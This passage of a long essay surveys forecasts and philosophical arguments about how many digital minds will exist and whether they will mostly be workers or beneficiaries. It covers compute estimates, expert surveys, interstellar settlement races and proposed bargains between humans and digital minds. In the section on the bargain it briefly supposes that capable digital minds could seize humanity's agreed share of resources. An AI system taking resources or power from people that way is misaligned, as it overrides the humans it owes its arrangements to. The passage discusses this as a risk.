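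The high demand column adds up the 97.5th percentile for every product, which amounts to assuming that all sixteen do exceptionally well together. The median column adds up the medians, so a product with less than a 50% chance of appearing contributes nothing. This probably makes the total too low. If five products each had an independent 40% chance of appearing, each would have a median of zero, but there would be a 92% chance that at least one appeared.

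The supply figures depend heavily on how much compute a mind needs. For both columns Shiller used a small language model, Llama-2 7B, which he puts at 1.4 × 10¹² operations a second. Using the human brain, at 10¹⁵, would cut the moderate figure for 2050 from 2.3 billion to 3.25 million. Across all his combinations of chip growth, allocation and mind size, the numbers for 2050 range from about a thousand to 222 trillion. That range is too wide to show how many digital minds there will be, but Shiller concludes from it that a shortage of compute probably won't limit their number, so what people want matters more.

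He also had to guess what share of compute would run digital minds. He allows anything from 0.001% to 10% of the world's peak capacity and thinks 0.001% to 0.1% is most plausible. A share near 10% would make sense if imitating the human brain turned out to be one of the best ways to build human-level AI, and a share near 0.001% would make sense if digital minds mostly oversaw much larger unconscious tools.

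This is similar to an estimate of q, but his percentages include companions as well as workers, concern observable traits rather than consciousness, and are shares of all chips, most of which he expects to stand idle. If only a tenth of capacity were in use, 0.1% of capacity would be 1% of the compute running. Shiller says the ends of the range aren't particularly principled. Still, he has thought carefully about the next few decades, and his guesses suggest he finds it plausible that nearly all compute will run something other than minds.

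### Companions and workers in the estimates

In Shiller's median case, most digital minds are virtual friends, personal assistants and game characters. These require no new robots, and today's language models seem capable in principle of being someone's friend. Companies already sell early versions, and demand for them is clear.

Shiller's forecasts for simulated people and office workers have much larger means than medians. For virtual employees in 2050, his median is zero, his mean is about 1.3 billion and his 97.5th percentile is almost 10 billion. A 60% chance of none and a 40% chance of 3.2 billion would give roughly the same median and mean. He thinks businesses are very likely to use AI for office work, but doubts that the AI will have enough of the five traits to count. If it does, there could be a huge number of digital workers.

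The number of companions is easier to predict because it depends on the number of humans. Someone might want a few virtual friends, but has only so many hours to talk to them. Research and planning have no such limit. Shiller therefore suggests that if digital minds become cheap, the vast majority may do economic work. But he also thinks the systems with the greatest economic potential may have the weakest claim to be minds.

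The next table uses his figures to compare one system of each kind over a year. The maximum trait score is 1, and the hours are those the system would experience if it were conscious.

| Kind of system | Trait score | Hours a year | Score × hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual friend | 0.87 | 312 | 270 |
| Robot pet | 0.87 | 1,095 | 950 |
| Virtual employee | 0.36 | 8,760 | 3,200 |
| Simulated person | 0.87 | 8,760 | 7,600 |
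| Virtual researcher | 0.36 | 87,600 | 32,000 |

A virtual friend runs for six hours a week. A virtual researcher runs all the time and fits ten years of experience into one, so by this measure it counts for more than a hundred friends, despite scoring 0.36 to the friend's 0.87. The comparison assumes that moral weight is proportional to the score. If an ordinary virtual researcher were not conscious at all, it would have no moral weight however long it ran.

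Nearly all of these systems would be workers if they were conscious. A virtual friend's job is to keep somebody company, so it is working as much as an accountant is. Simulated people are harder to classify because they would pursue their own goals and relationships in a virtual world while humans studied them or watched them for entertainment. Shiller expects some of their makers to be benevolent and others malevolent. Someone who created a simulated village because they wanted its inhabitants to be happy would be creating beneficiaries.

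Two other kinds come closer to living for their own sake. "Free agents" would have no assigned job and could pursue their own interests, but Shiller expects few of them, because they would be risky and nobody has a clear reason to build them. "Avatars" would be digital versions of particular people, mostly people who had died, and might include uploads. His mean forecast for 2050 is about 344,000 avatars, or 0.003% of the total. Uploads make up most of the population in Arel's future, but in Shiller's forecast they are only a niche product for people facing death.

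Shiller notes that without regulation some free agents might reproduce, which could lead to very large numbers of them, and that his model leaves this out. Hanson and Bostrom thought such self-copying would determine the long-run population.

### What the surveyed experts expected

Caviola and Saad conducted their survey in February and March 2025. They counted only minds whose capacity for welfare was at least roughly that of a typical human. The median respondent thought there was a 90% chance that such minds are possible in principle and a 73% chance that somebody will eventually create one. For questions about what digital minds would be like, they asked respondents to assume that the first would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. On that assumption, the median respondent expected all digital minds together to have as much welfare capacity as a billion humans within five years.

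The median respondent expected 10% of digital minds to be designed specifically for social interaction with humans, but about a third expected most of them to be. The median answer seems to conflict with Shiller's median case, in which companions dominate. The difference may be partly because his trait scores are higher for systems with a personality, which companions need and many workers don't. An expert who thinks consciousness comes with intelligence could expect far more conscious digital researchers than conscious companions.

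The 10% figure doesn't show how many digital minds would be workers. Most of the social ones would be workers, and the other 90% could include both workers, such as accountants, and non-workers, such as simulated villagers and uploads living in leisure.

Opinion also divided on whether developers would create digital minds deliberately or as by-products. This question bears more directly on the split between servants and beneficiaries, because people who run a mind for its own benefit will usually have meant to create it. The share of minds created deliberately is therefore a rough upper limit on the share of beneficiaries. The share of beneficiaries could be much smaller, since a company might deliberately make its virtual friends conscious to sell more of them. The disagreement is also a reason not to assume that workers will be unconscious unless somebody decides otherwise.

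Some respondents expected the welfare of digital minds to be positive overall because people would design them for well-being, or the minds would modify themselves until they were happy. Others were more pessimistic because they expected developers to neglect welfare, owners to mistreat their systems, and training to cause suffering. Most respondents thought only a small share of welfare would occur before deployment, but some thought intense suffering during training might outweigh everything digital minds felt later.

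The optimists' reasons best fit minds that somebody cares about or that control their own design, while the pessimists' reasons best fit minds that someone is using for something else. So two respondents might both have expected a good balance, one because most digital minds would be beneficiaries and the other because workers would enjoy their jobs. They would disagree about both the split and wL but give the same answer, so the average of everyone's answers can't separate the two issues.

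Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who think digital minds are likely or important. They recruited partly through digital minds research groups and AI safety organisations. The 67 respondents included 18 digital minds researchers, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, and only seven professional forecasters. The median estimate of the probability of digital minds by 2040 was 50.5% among the digital minds researchers, 50% among the AI specialists and 15% among the forecasters. Seven people are too few to show that forecasters in general are sceptical, but the gap suggests that a different mix of respondents could have given quite different results.

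The effect on the answers about welfare is less clear. People who study digital minds may know more about how things could go wrong, or may have entered the field because they already feared bad outcomes. Caviola and Saad recommend reading their results alongside a survey of AI researchers by Dreksler, Caviola and others, which is larger and more representative but covered a narrower set of questions. The median researcher in that survey gave 2050 as the year by which there would be a 50% chance of AI with subjective experience, as did the median member of the American public.

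### Why the forecasts don't settle the split

Neither study covered how compute would be split between minds that work and minds whose lives people value for their own sake. Shiller grouped systems by type of product, and Caviola and Saad asked separately about purpose, origin and welfare. These categories only partly match that split.

The forecasts also stop too early. Shiller forecasts only to 2050 and assumes that, at least in the near future, people will build digital minds to serve existing human needs. This assumption is reasonable for a market forecast, but it excludes most beneficiaries. Many of Caviola and Saad's questions extend only about ten years beyond the first digital mind. In both periods, humans would still be deciding what to buy, companies would still be looking for customers, and most of the work of building a spacefaring civilisation would lie ahead.

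On Shiller's most optimistic assumptions, the world's AI chips could perform about 3 × 10²⁷ operations a second by 2050, or about 10³⁷ over a century of continuous use. Stein-Perlman's long-run future uses more than 10⁸⁰ operations, so even a perfect forecast for this century would cover less than one part in 10⁴³ of the compute whose use determines how good that future is.

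## How much work a technologically mature civilisation would need

Arel's forecast depends on the late share, the fraction of compute that still goes to work after a civilisation has solved its early problems. If compute stays constant, a civilisation that uses 90% of it for work for a million years and 1% for the next ten billion years has a lifetime work share of about 1.01%. If the late share is 50% instead, the lifetime share is about 50%.

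The early period could matter more if people used up resources during it. The universe is cooling, and colder computers can do more with the same energy, so saving energy for later allows more computation. Sandberg (2018) warns in *Space races* that using resources too early could reduce the computation they allow by a factor of 10³⁰.

Arel expects the late share to be close to zero, while people who expect a world of workers think competition will force everyone to keep working indefinitely.

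### Investment and consumption

Economists call spending "investment" if it raises later output and "consumption" if people want the result for its own sake. Using compute to build more computers is investment, and using it to run beneficiary minds is consumption.

Fast growth favours building more computers over running good lives now. Suppose a unit of compute can either run a good life for a year or spend the year building computers, which permanently adds a fifth of a unit. Its owner values a good life this year 5% more than the same life next year. To her, the added compute is worth four times (0.20 ÷ 0.05) as much as a good life this year, so she builds. She should put everything into building until growth falls to 5% a year. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) derives a similar rule for a space colony that can either build up its own economy or launch probes to settle other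 stars. The colony should build only until its growth rate falls to the rate at which delay makes a launch less valuable.

If growth starts at 20% a year and falls by one percentage point each year, the owner builds for 15 years and ends up with 6.5 times the starting compute. Someone who cared equally about good lives whenever they happened would build for 20 years, until growth stopped, and end up with 7.4 times the starting compute.

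Growth has to slow eventually, partly because every colony takes up space, as *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) points out. Investment then falls to the amount needed to replace worn-out equipment, which could still be large. Suppose building one unit of computers uses five units of compute for a year. If computers last 500 years, a civilisation with 1,000 units must replace two of them each year, which takes 1% of its compute. If they last 50 years, replacement takes 10%, and if they last ten years, it takes half.

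### Which kinds of work would last

| Kind of work | Total, as the civilisation grows | Long-run share of compute |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Roughly fixed | Falls towards zero |
| Maintenance | Grows in proportion | Constant |
| Administration | Grows in proportion, or faster | Constant or rising |
| Expansion | Grows, then ends when no reachable space is left | Falls to zero |
| Defence | Depends on rivals | Anything from almost none to almost all |

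The amount of research need not grow with the civilisation, because one discovery can serve every colony. Hanson finds it plausible that technology will stop improving once people know the laws of physics well and have explored a very wide range of designs. Some people might go on doing mathematics for pleasure, but that would count as consumption rather than work.

Maintenance work grows with the number of machines. It may involve moving a lot of matter but very little computation. If so, it would use a much smaller share of the civilisation's compute than of its energy.

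The amount of administrative work depends on how much distant places interact. Hanson (2008), in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, assumes that developing neighbouring star systems together brings few savings, and notes that long-distance communication is expensive. If each system therefore runs itself, administration takes a constant share of all work. That share could grow if some authority had to settle disputes between systems, because the number of pairs that might have a dispute rises faster than the number of systems, from 45 pairs among 10 systems to 4,950 among 100.

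A civilisation's expansion would eventually end because the growth of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach. Settling everything within reach would take billions of years but could use only a small share of the total resources. By Sandberg's figures, a civilisation that turned all the mass of one solar system into probes and energy could send more than 5 million kilograms of probes to each of 10²² stars at about 96% of the speed of light.

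The amount of work needed for defence is the hardest to predict. If threats come only from outside, only the star systems near the border need much protection. The border's area grows with the square of the civilisation's radius and the volume with its cube, so a civilisation ten times as wide would need to spend a tenth as large a share of its work on defence. If rivals live among each other, every system needs defences, and an arms race could take up almost all of the civilisation's work.

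### The race for empty systems

In a 1998 paper, Hanson considers what colonists would be like after a very long race for unsettled stars. He assumes that nothing travels faster than light, that technology no longer improves, and that nobody can enforce property rights in an empty system, so whoever lands first keeps it. He also assumes that colonists have varied values and are free to act on them, and he ignores differences in how hard systems are to defend.

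Suppose each colony at the front launches 1,000 probes and two of them survive to found new colonies. The number of colonies then doubles every generation. A colony could therefore launch sooner, with fewer probes, and still leave one successor. Its descendants would pull ahead, and others would have to copy them or fall behind. This continues until, on average, only one of each colony's probes survives. A colony that spent anything on leisure would have lost the lead long before then.

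In his 2008 chapter, Hanson compared life at the front to the lives of most wild plants and animals, or of humans near subsistence. He gave at least a 5% chance that his assumptions would apply well to at least 5% of our descendants in a million years.

But only about 0.3% of the settled systems would be in the racing zone if it were a million light years deep and the settled region had a radius of a billion light years. In 1998, Hanson expected the regions behind the front to hold very few colonists, all in a hurry to catch up, and large amounts of unused resources. That would make C small in the formula, and the civilisation would be nearly empty instead of full of workers.

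Hanson's 2008 chapter makes that emptiness look less likely. The race selects only weakly against leaving a few colonists behind, and a few would be enough to fill a region. Because settled systems could repel invaders, whatever those colonists wanted would shape the region for a very long time. Wei Dai had earlier asked on a mailing list whether the pressure to race would apply only at the borders. In his reply, *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), Hanson doubted that the interior would stay untouched for long but said someone would have to work out a model to see.

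### Rivals who want growth for its own sake

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in a 2025 talk that agreements could stop some races for galaxies but not others. If two groups both want to do something with the galaxies, neither wants to burn them for speed, so both would welcome a deal. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about such deals. He worries more about what he calls locusts, whose only aim is to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Locusts would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner, and no better use for it would tempt them.

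This undermines a reassuring idea, which Carlsmith traces to Paul Christiano, that people with good values can adopt any strategy their rivals adopt and use what they gain for better ends. Carlsmith lists other ways the idea could fail. The most competitive strategy might involve suffering or tyranny, good people might refuse to lie and steal, or someone who stopped to think about the consequences might lose to someone who didn't.

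He thinks the best futures would probably require limits on creating such agents. Enforcing those limits could bring dangers such as totalitarian rule and stagnation. He doesn't assume that a locust world would be worthless, because locusts would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships, and consciousness might come with that intelligence. In the formula, a locust world could therefore have a high conscious share of work, but nobody can predict the locusts' welfare.

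How bad the problem is depends on the physics, and Carlsmith says he isn't an expert on it. One person who replied to the talk thought there was perhaps an 80% chance that defenders have the advantage in space, and so guessed that doing nothing about locusts would lose about 20% of the future's expected value.

### Racing first and living well later

Carl Shulman's *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading*, a 2012 post on his blog Reflective Disequilibrium, compares locusts with a kinder rival. These "Eudaimonians" want to fill star systems with people who lead rich, happy lives. The Eudaimonians travel at nearly the maximum speed until they have reached the most distant galaxies they can, and only then start turning resources into welfare.

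The delay puts the Eudaimonians at very little disadvantage because they only need to carry an instruction. A probe must already contain an AI, star charts and a huge library of technology. Shulman supposes that the instruction would add about a billionth to this data and, because data is a small part of the probe's mass, might slow the probe by a trillionth. Over 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would fall 0.01 light years behind, or about four days at the speed of light. Meteorites and uneven distances between stars would make a much bigger difference.

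A lag of a trillionth of the distance travelled would be decisive only if there were far more room to expand. For two civilisations that started ten light years apart, the lag would reach ten light years after 10 trillion light years of travel. That is a thousand times further than either would go in this example, and galaxies that far away are out of reach. Shulman also thinks error-correcting codes would keep the instruction intact, whereas genes change a little with every generation.

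The Eudaimonians would also burn resources for speed when this won them more than it used up, such as burning one galaxy to win two others. This only partly answers Carlsmith's case, because the Locusts would burn a galaxy even to win half a galaxy's worth, and so get a small lead that the Eudaimonians had good reason to refuse. Shulman expects such chances to become rarer as empty space runs out. He notes that if the Eudaimonians settled only half the reachable universe, the result could still be half as good as settling all of it.

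Hanson broadly agreed in the comments, provided the colonists were patient enough, which he thought would take a lot of foresight and self-control. A reply pointed out that it is easier to program self-control into a probe than to find a human with that much patience.

Another commenter asked whether the probes might suffer, with each one experiencing something like starvation when it ran out of energy. Shulman answered that probes would consist mostly of engines, fuel and shielding, and that factories and weapons would also do little computing. He thought that even if the control systems felt as bad as possible, this would hardly change the total. The commenter then decided that their view had been somewhat too pessimistic. If Shulman is right, devoting many resources to expansion or weapons would reduce total compute much more than it would raise the share used by working minds.

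### How much speed and safety cost

A race wastes less if extra resources buy little extra speed. Sandberg considers a group that uses a fraction f of its mass for probes and converts the rest into energy to launch them. The speed of the probes is then

v = c√(1 − f²)

where c is the speed of light. With half the mass in probes, they travel at 87% of light speed, and with a tenth at 99.5%. With a hundredth they reach 99.995%, so the last step gives up nine tenths of the probes for half a percentage point. Collisions with dust and gas would destroy probes above some speed anyway. When everybody travels at that limit, a group can only spend more by sending extra probes in the hope that one gets lucky. Sandberg concludes that the resources needed for speed would be very small compared with what the settlers could reach.

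Sandberg disagrees with Hanson partly because they consider journeys of different lengths. Hanson assumes that no probe could reliably travel a million light years in one voyage, so colonists make many short trips and competition eliminates slow colonists over many generations. Sandberg has in mind voyages between galaxies, which would leave few generations for selection.

Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) quotes an argument that invaders must carry the fuel they need to slow down on arrival. On Sandberg's figures, a ship with an ideal rocket needs a total mass of 3.7 times its payload to stop from 87% of light speed, and about 20 times to stop from 99.5%. For a fusion rocket, his formula gives about 64,000 times even at 87%. Settlers have to brake too, but they can send a tiny payload to an empty system, while an invader must arrive with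 enough to beat defenders who can use a star's resources.

This gives defenders an advantage in each battle, but attackers can choose where to fight. Suppose two civilisations each have 100 star systems with one unit of resources per system, and that taking a system requires 1,000 times as many resources as defending it. If one side used all 100 of its units to attack a single system, that system would need a tenth of a unit to survive. Help from elsewhere would take years to arrive, so every system would have to devote 10% of its resources to defence. With 1,000 systems on each side, each system would need all its resources to survive such an attack.

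Such an attack would use up 1,000 units and gain at most one, so nobody who wanted resources would try it. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, argues more generally that if defenders have the advantage, attackers will lose more than they gain and there won't be much violence. Sandberg adds that defenders could destroy their own resources and leave an invader with nothing, though he acknowledges that this works only if the invader wants resources. It would not stop a rival who only wanted the defenders gone. Hanson also suspects that long-range weapons capable of wrecking a system might be within an attacker's means even if conquest isn't.

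### One government for everyone

A government covering the whole civilisation could end the race by dividing up empty systems in advance, and then keep defence spending low. Bostrom gives a reason why markets alone might not protect good lives. A million people might all want there to be minds that enjoy their lives in the distant future, but each would spend their money on something else because one person's contribution would make almost no difference. A government could tax them all to pay for those minds.

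It would have to act early. Hanson thinks later and richer expeditions could overtake anyone who left without permission while the economy near Earth is still growing fast, but that once growth slows, colonists who are far enough ahead can do as they like, because threats from home can no longer reach them in time. Sandberg also thinks people must settle the ground rules before they lose contact.

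Enforcing the rules might itself create work. Bostrom agrees with Shulman that copying errors are preventable, but points out that minds also change as they learn, grow and gain new abilities. Preventing every dangerous change might require a completely static society, which he considers undesirable in itself. The taxes and subsidies he prefers would require the government to monitor billions of systems indefinitely, so part of what it saved on defence would go to administration.

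| Position | Travel speed | Defence | Agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson | Many short trips, so small differences in speed add up | Settled systems can usually hold out against invaders | Nobody can enforce claims to empty systems |
| Carlsmith | Burning resources might buy a useful lead | Might be expensive | Work with most rivals but not with locusts |
| Shulman | Plans for good lives cost about a trillionth of a probe's speed | Cheap enough to keep what settlers have claimed | Not needed if probes keep their original goals |
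| Sandberg | Dust and radiation set a limit that everyone can reach | Invading for resources never pays | Must come before settlers lose contact |
| Bostrom's single government | Nobody can outrun it | No serious rival outside it | Hold indefinitely |

### What would settle the matter

It would be most useful to know how the resources needed to defend a settled system compare with those needed to capture it or only to destroy it. If defenders needed a thousandth of their resources, even against a rival who concentrated everything on one target, defence would add almost nothing to the late share of compute used for work. If each system had to use half of its resources for defence, and much of that went to conscious strategists and guards, work would take a large share of compute for as long as the rivalry lasted.

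Engineers could also narrow down how far a probe can travel in one voyage and how fast it can go before dust destroys it. If probes could reliably travel hundreds of millions of light years per voyage, Hanson's race would have few generations in which to select for the fastest colonists. If they had to stop every few light years, there would be many millions of generations, and even a slight advantage might affect which colonists prevail.

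Shulman's plan depends on whether goals can survive billions of years of learning as well as copying. Long experiments with self-modifying AI systems could provide some evidence, although none could last nearly that long.

Even in a civilisation without rivals, the amount of work needed would depend on how long computers last and how much compute it takes to replace them. If replacing a computer takes a ten-thousandth of the compute it provides over its lifetime, upkeep could be as small as Arel expects. If it takes a tenth, at least a tenth of all compute would always be used for work.

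## What those who control the remaining compute would run

If upkeep and defence take little compute, a mature civilisation will have a large surplus of compute after doing the necessary work. The formula's a would then be small, but b might be small too, because the surplus produces beneficiary minds only if someone who controls it wants them to exist. Suppose work takes 10% of compute, all the workers are conscious, and welfare per unit of compute is −1 for workers and +1 for beneficiaries. This future is good only if the owners give beneficiary minds more than a ninth of the surplus, and they could find many other uses for it.

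| Use of the surplus | Who might want it | Effect in the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Longer and richer lives for the owners | Owners who have uploaded themselves | Raises b |
| Copies and descendants | People who want more of themselves or their families | Raises b, if the copies live for their own sake |
| Good lives for strangers | Altruists | Raises b |
| Lavish services and entertainment | Owners with expensive tastes | Raises a if the hosts and characters are conscious; otherwise none |
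| Monuments, empty galaxies, stored energy | Collectors, conservationists, savers | None for now |
| Suffering | Sadists and extortionists | Adds a separate negative term |

People could create digital minds with good lives for selfish reasons. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse imagine someone who wants 2,000 blissful copies of themselves twice as much as 1,000. That person would create beneficiaries out of vanity. Others might want shrines to themselves, or a larger galactic art installation than their rival's, which would benefit nobody else.

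Surplus spent on services can create more work, as in the earlier example of a simulated city full of conscious hosts. This is one way Futerman could be right that labourers' minds might hold much of the future's value. He also suggested that conscious AIs might be "small minds", numerous and individually not very clever. People would then face much the same difficulties in deciding how to treat them as they do with insects.

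### When people have everything they want for themselves

According to one argument, most of the surplus would go to good causes even if people were only slightly altruistic, because people tire of spending on themselves, but someone who wants more good lives to exist can always want another.

Suppose a woman gets ln(x) satisfaction from spending x on herself, where x is measured in average incomes, and y/1,000,000 from spending y on good lives for strangers. An extra unit adds 1/x if she spends it on herself and a millionth if she spends it on strangers, so she spends only on herself until x reaches a million. With 100,000 incomes she spends nothing on strangers, but with a billion she spends a million on herself and the other 99.9% on strangers. Forethought expects advanced AI to make the people who decide society's course millions or even billions of times richer than people are today.

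The result changes if she also likes shrines and gets z/500,000 from spending z on them. She now stops spending on herself at 500,000 and puts everything else into shrines, so the strangers get nothing, however rich she becomes. As wealth grows, the extra money goes to whichever insatiable taste is strongest, which may not be a taste for good lives.

Today's billionaires offer some evidence about what very rich people do with their money. Forethought puts their total wealth at about $16 trillion, which would yield about $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. This probably understates how much they will eventually give, since some will give more later or in their wills, and none of them is a million times richer than an ordinary rich person. Still, it gives little support to the idea that wealth makes people altruistic.

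### Trading the distant galaxies

A small minority could end up with most of the surplus by trading for it with people who have little use for it. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* puts the number of galaxies within reach at 20 billion. Suppose 100 people share them equally. Ninety-nine want only a wonderful life in the Milky Way, while the last wants as many good lives as possible and doesn't care where they are. He offers the others his hundredth of the Milky Way in exchange for their distant galaxies. The trade gives them more of the only galaxy they care about and gives him all the others, which raises the share going to his project from 1% to almost 100%.

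The trade is much less favourable to him if other people also want distant galaxies. Forethought roughly guesses that altruists would be about ten times as common among people with insatiable tastes as in the whole population. In the example, one person in 100 is an altruist, so altruists would make up about a tenth of people with such tastes. Nine of the other 99 would be collectors or shrine-builders who bid against him. If all ten were equally eager, he would get about a tenth of the galaxies.

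If work took 10% of all compute and a tenth of the surplus went to beneficiary minds, they would get 9% of all compute (b = 9%). With workers at −1, V/C would be −0.01 if beneficiaries were at +1, and +1.7 if they were at +20. Whether trade makes this future good on balance therefore depends heavily on how good the altruist is at creating good lives.

Trade could do more for the workers. In the earlier example of an economy with 900 units of anxious workers and 100 units of beneficiaries, making the workers contented took another 18 units. Whoever controls the 100 beneficiary units could supply those 18 through trade, even if the workers' owners didn't care about the workers at all. Forethought argues more generally that when better treatment takes few resources, a minority who care about digital minds can secure it by trading with a majority who don't.

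Altruists who disagree about what makes a life good might also trade with each other. Suppose hedonists and people who value wisdom each control 50 units of compute. Working separately, each group gets 50 units of what it values. If they pool their compute to run minds that are both blissful and wise, and each group considers these minds 80% as good as the ones it would run alone, each gets the equivalent of 80 units. Pooling helps both groups only if that figure is above 50%, and Forethought doubts that it often would be, since a mind designed to be as blissful as possible may have little room for wisdom.

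The timing of these deals also matters. Someone who still lacks personal comforts might sell a claim to a distant galaxy cheaply. Once she has every comfort, her only remaining desires are those that more resources can always satisfy further, so she will want a much higher price.

### Whether patience favours the generous

In 2013 Paul Christiano described two reasons why the future might be good. People might bargain with each other to get good lives for themselves, or altruists might use their influence to create a good world. He thought the second would matter more, and gave an evolutionary argument for expecting altruists to have a great deal of influence:

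1. Anyone who cares about the distant future has a reason to survive and gather resources now, whatever they eventually want to do with them.
2. Animals and human institutions have mostly been bad at planning that far ahead, and have passed on their values imperfectly.
3. Machines could plan well and copy their values exactly, so natural selection would no longer favour those who want growth for its own sake.
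4. Selection would still favour patience, because patient people save more and invest more in their descendants.
5. So people who mainly care about their own near future will lose influence.
6. When people think about the distant future, their preferences are more generous and more alike than their everyday wants.

Suppose patient people begin with half the world's wealth and reinvest all their returns, growing 2% richer each year, while impatient people spend half their returns and grow 1% richer. After 500 years the patient would own about 99% of the wealth, but after ten years they would own only 52.5%. Forethought objects that the most important decisions may come too early for this to have much effect. It adds that a patient person can still be selfish or devoted to a bad cause. Carlsmith's locusts are also perfectly patient, and if they grow faster than everyone else, patience alone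 won't protect the others.

The last step is probably the weakest. Christiano admitted that his impression of what people want came mostly from academics and intellectuals, and people give up nothing by what they say about the distant future. He thought the outcome of successful bargaining might be about ten times worse than his own ideal, but probably not a thousand times. A later critic doubted that people with such values would have disproportionate influence, or would succeed even if they had it, and concluded that nobody can put a precise probability on the future being good.

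Christiano also thought that altruists would produce most of the value even if they controlled only 1% of resources. This requires each unit of their resources to do more than 99 times as much good as a unit of everyone else's. He expected a large gap because selfish people have little motive to create as many new minds as they could, or to make sure those minds enjoy life. They might devote nearly everything to automation that feels nothing, or create minds that crave survival but have no joy. So if Christiano is right about selfish people and wrong about the growth of altruism, there may be few beneficiary minds even in a rich and peaceful civilisation.

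### Whether people would agree on what to create

Even if most people wanted to use the surplus for good, they would still have to decide what that meant. Forethought thinks this is harder than it looks, because a future that fails in one respect can lose most of its value. If a future's value is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, each factor averages 0.5 but the product averages only about 0.03. The factors might include the number of minds, how good their experiences are and how free they are.

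People seem to agree about much of this today because almost everyone wants health and prosperity, which are useful whatever else a person values. Forethought compares moral opinion to a group of walkers who set out from the same place, each in any direction. After ten metres they will still be close together, but after 100 miles they probably won't be. A person who wants the most pleasure and a person who wants the most achievement would both vote for hospitals today, but they might want to run very different minds on a computer the size of a planet.

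Superintelligent advisers could correct mistakes of fact and logic, but it is less certain that people would take their advice. Forethought gives the example of someone who is buying their partner a birthday present and suspects that, after endless ethical reflection, they would no longer think their partner deserved special treatment. Most people in that position would buy the present anyway.

Deeper moral reflection may not lead people to act on the same values. If there are objective moral truths, most people might find them too alien to want to act on them, even after learning them. If there aren't, people who start from different values have little reason to reach the same ones. Forethought therefore expects more from trade between people who disagree than from universal agreement. MacAskill once estimated that the future, if humanity survives, would have an expected value of less than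 1% of what it could be. Because of these arguments, he now estimates 5% to 10%.

### The 99.99% bargain

Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise between people who want the future for humans and people who want as much welfare as possible. They compare three policies:

- A: humans get all the resources.
- B: digital super-beneficiaries get all the resources.
- C: super-beneficiaries get 99.99% and humans get 0.01%.

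Someone who counts only total welfare would think C about 99.99% as good as B. An ordinary person might think C at least 90% as good as A, because digital minds would create so much wealth. If civilisation reached 10²² stars and eight billion people shared 0.01% of them, each person would have about 125 million stars.

The bargain is attractive when neither side knows who will win. A coin toss between A and B gives humans an even chance of everything or nothing, and C is clearly better. But humans hold all the power at the start. If C is worth 90% as much to them as A, and they are more than 90% sure of keeping control, self-interest favours refusing the bargain. They might still accept it because they are unsure which side is morally right, which is another reason Shulman and Bostrom give for it.

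Super-beneficiaries don't exist yet, so someone has to negotiate on their behalf. Bostrom and Shulman point out that people who care about total welfare don't mind when or where it occurs, so they might take most of their share in faraway galaxies in the distant future, leaving nearer resources for others to use sooner.

In a later discussion, Bostrom and Shulman suggest that everyone should at least have access to a fantastically good life. They see a somewhat weaker case for giving each person a quadrillionth of all accessible resources, or 0.0008% in total for eight billion people. They see the weakest case for humanity controlling a significant fraction, such as 10%. That would be a thousand times the human share in C but would still leave 90% for digital minds.

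The agreement would be harder to keep than to make. Once digital minds were more numerous and more capable, they could take the humans' share, or humans could break their promise before then. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to preserve the arrangement and pass it on to their successors. They acknowledge that designing citizens to consent to an existing order raises some of the same objections as designing contented servants. But they compare the human share to what societies already spend on expensive minorities, such as the elderly, white rhinos and the British royal family.

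### Digital minds that decide for themselves

The bargain treats digital minds as recipients of resources, but they might also decide how to use those resources. If they have the same moral status as humans, democratic principles would give them the vote, and because they can copy themselves, they would soon be an overwhelming majority. Shulman and Bostrom observe that they would then control taxation and property. They could vote themselves the surplus and would presumably spend much of it on their own lives, so digital minds that began as workers would become beneficiaries.

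Digital minds benefit from freedom only if they also have resources. A digital lawyer who is free to quit, but earns just enough to rent the computer she runs on, has nothing left to spend on herself. If she owned shares in the firms she works for, or drew an income from public land, she could make use of her freedom. Bostrom and Shulman think successfully aligned AIs may be owed compensation for the great benefits they bring to others.

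If digital minds can vote, a firm could gain a million votes by making a million minds that reliably support its preferred candidate. Minds designed to want whatever their owners want would vote to give their owners the surplus. Shulman and Bostrom imagine humans who could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, and think that societies would soon limit how often people used it. They suggest that similar limits on copying might be fair for digital minds, and that copies might have to share a vote, as in the reading group's proposal.

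Limits of this kind could preserve elections without determining what voters want. Forethought notes that if something about human values matters in itself, a digital majority with different values could cause the loss of almost everything worthwhile. Someone who cares only about welfare should worry less, because minds that control their own design have a strong reason to make their own lives go well. They might still fail to, if they care more about expansion or a cause than about how they feel.

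### Minds made to suffer

Some owners might use part of the surplus to cause suffering. Those who wanted only entertainment would have easy substitutes. Bostrom and Shulman think a contented digital actor could play a grieving widow, as human actors do, and that characters who show pain but feel none might also be acceptable. However, an actor who imagined the widow in enough detail might create a separate mind that really grieved. Preventing abuse could therefore require inspecting privately owned computers, and even the minds that run on them. The inspectors could be digital minds that forget what they saw, like the ones Shulman proposed for checking treaties.

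People who don't enjoy cruelty might still create suffering to extract concessions. Suppose Bob wants animals to live well and Alice doesn't care either way. Alice can threaten to mistreat a large number of animals unless Bob gives her some of his galaxies. The threat works only because Bob cares, so the people who care most about others living well are the easiest to extort. If Bob gives in, he has fewer galaxies to use for good lives, but if he refuses, Alice may carry out the threat to show that she meant it.

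Forethought takes seriously even a small chance that people would carry out threats to create suffering, partly because suffering might take much less compute to create than happiness. If a unit of compute can create 100 times as much suffering as happiness, using 1% of the surplus to carry out such threats would more than cancel the good done by the other 99%. It isn't obvious that everyone would accept laws against these threats, or that the laws would last. Forethought adds that little has been published on this because drawing attention to threats can make them more likely.

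Threats weaken the case for relying on trade. The same bargaining that could let one altruist buy billions of unwanted galaxies also gives others a reason to find out what he can't bear and threaten to do it. Shulman and Bostrom think any compromise should include measures against the efficient production of misery, even if they leave humans somewhat worse off, because almost every moral view gives great weight to preventing such misery.

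### Rushed and incurious leaders

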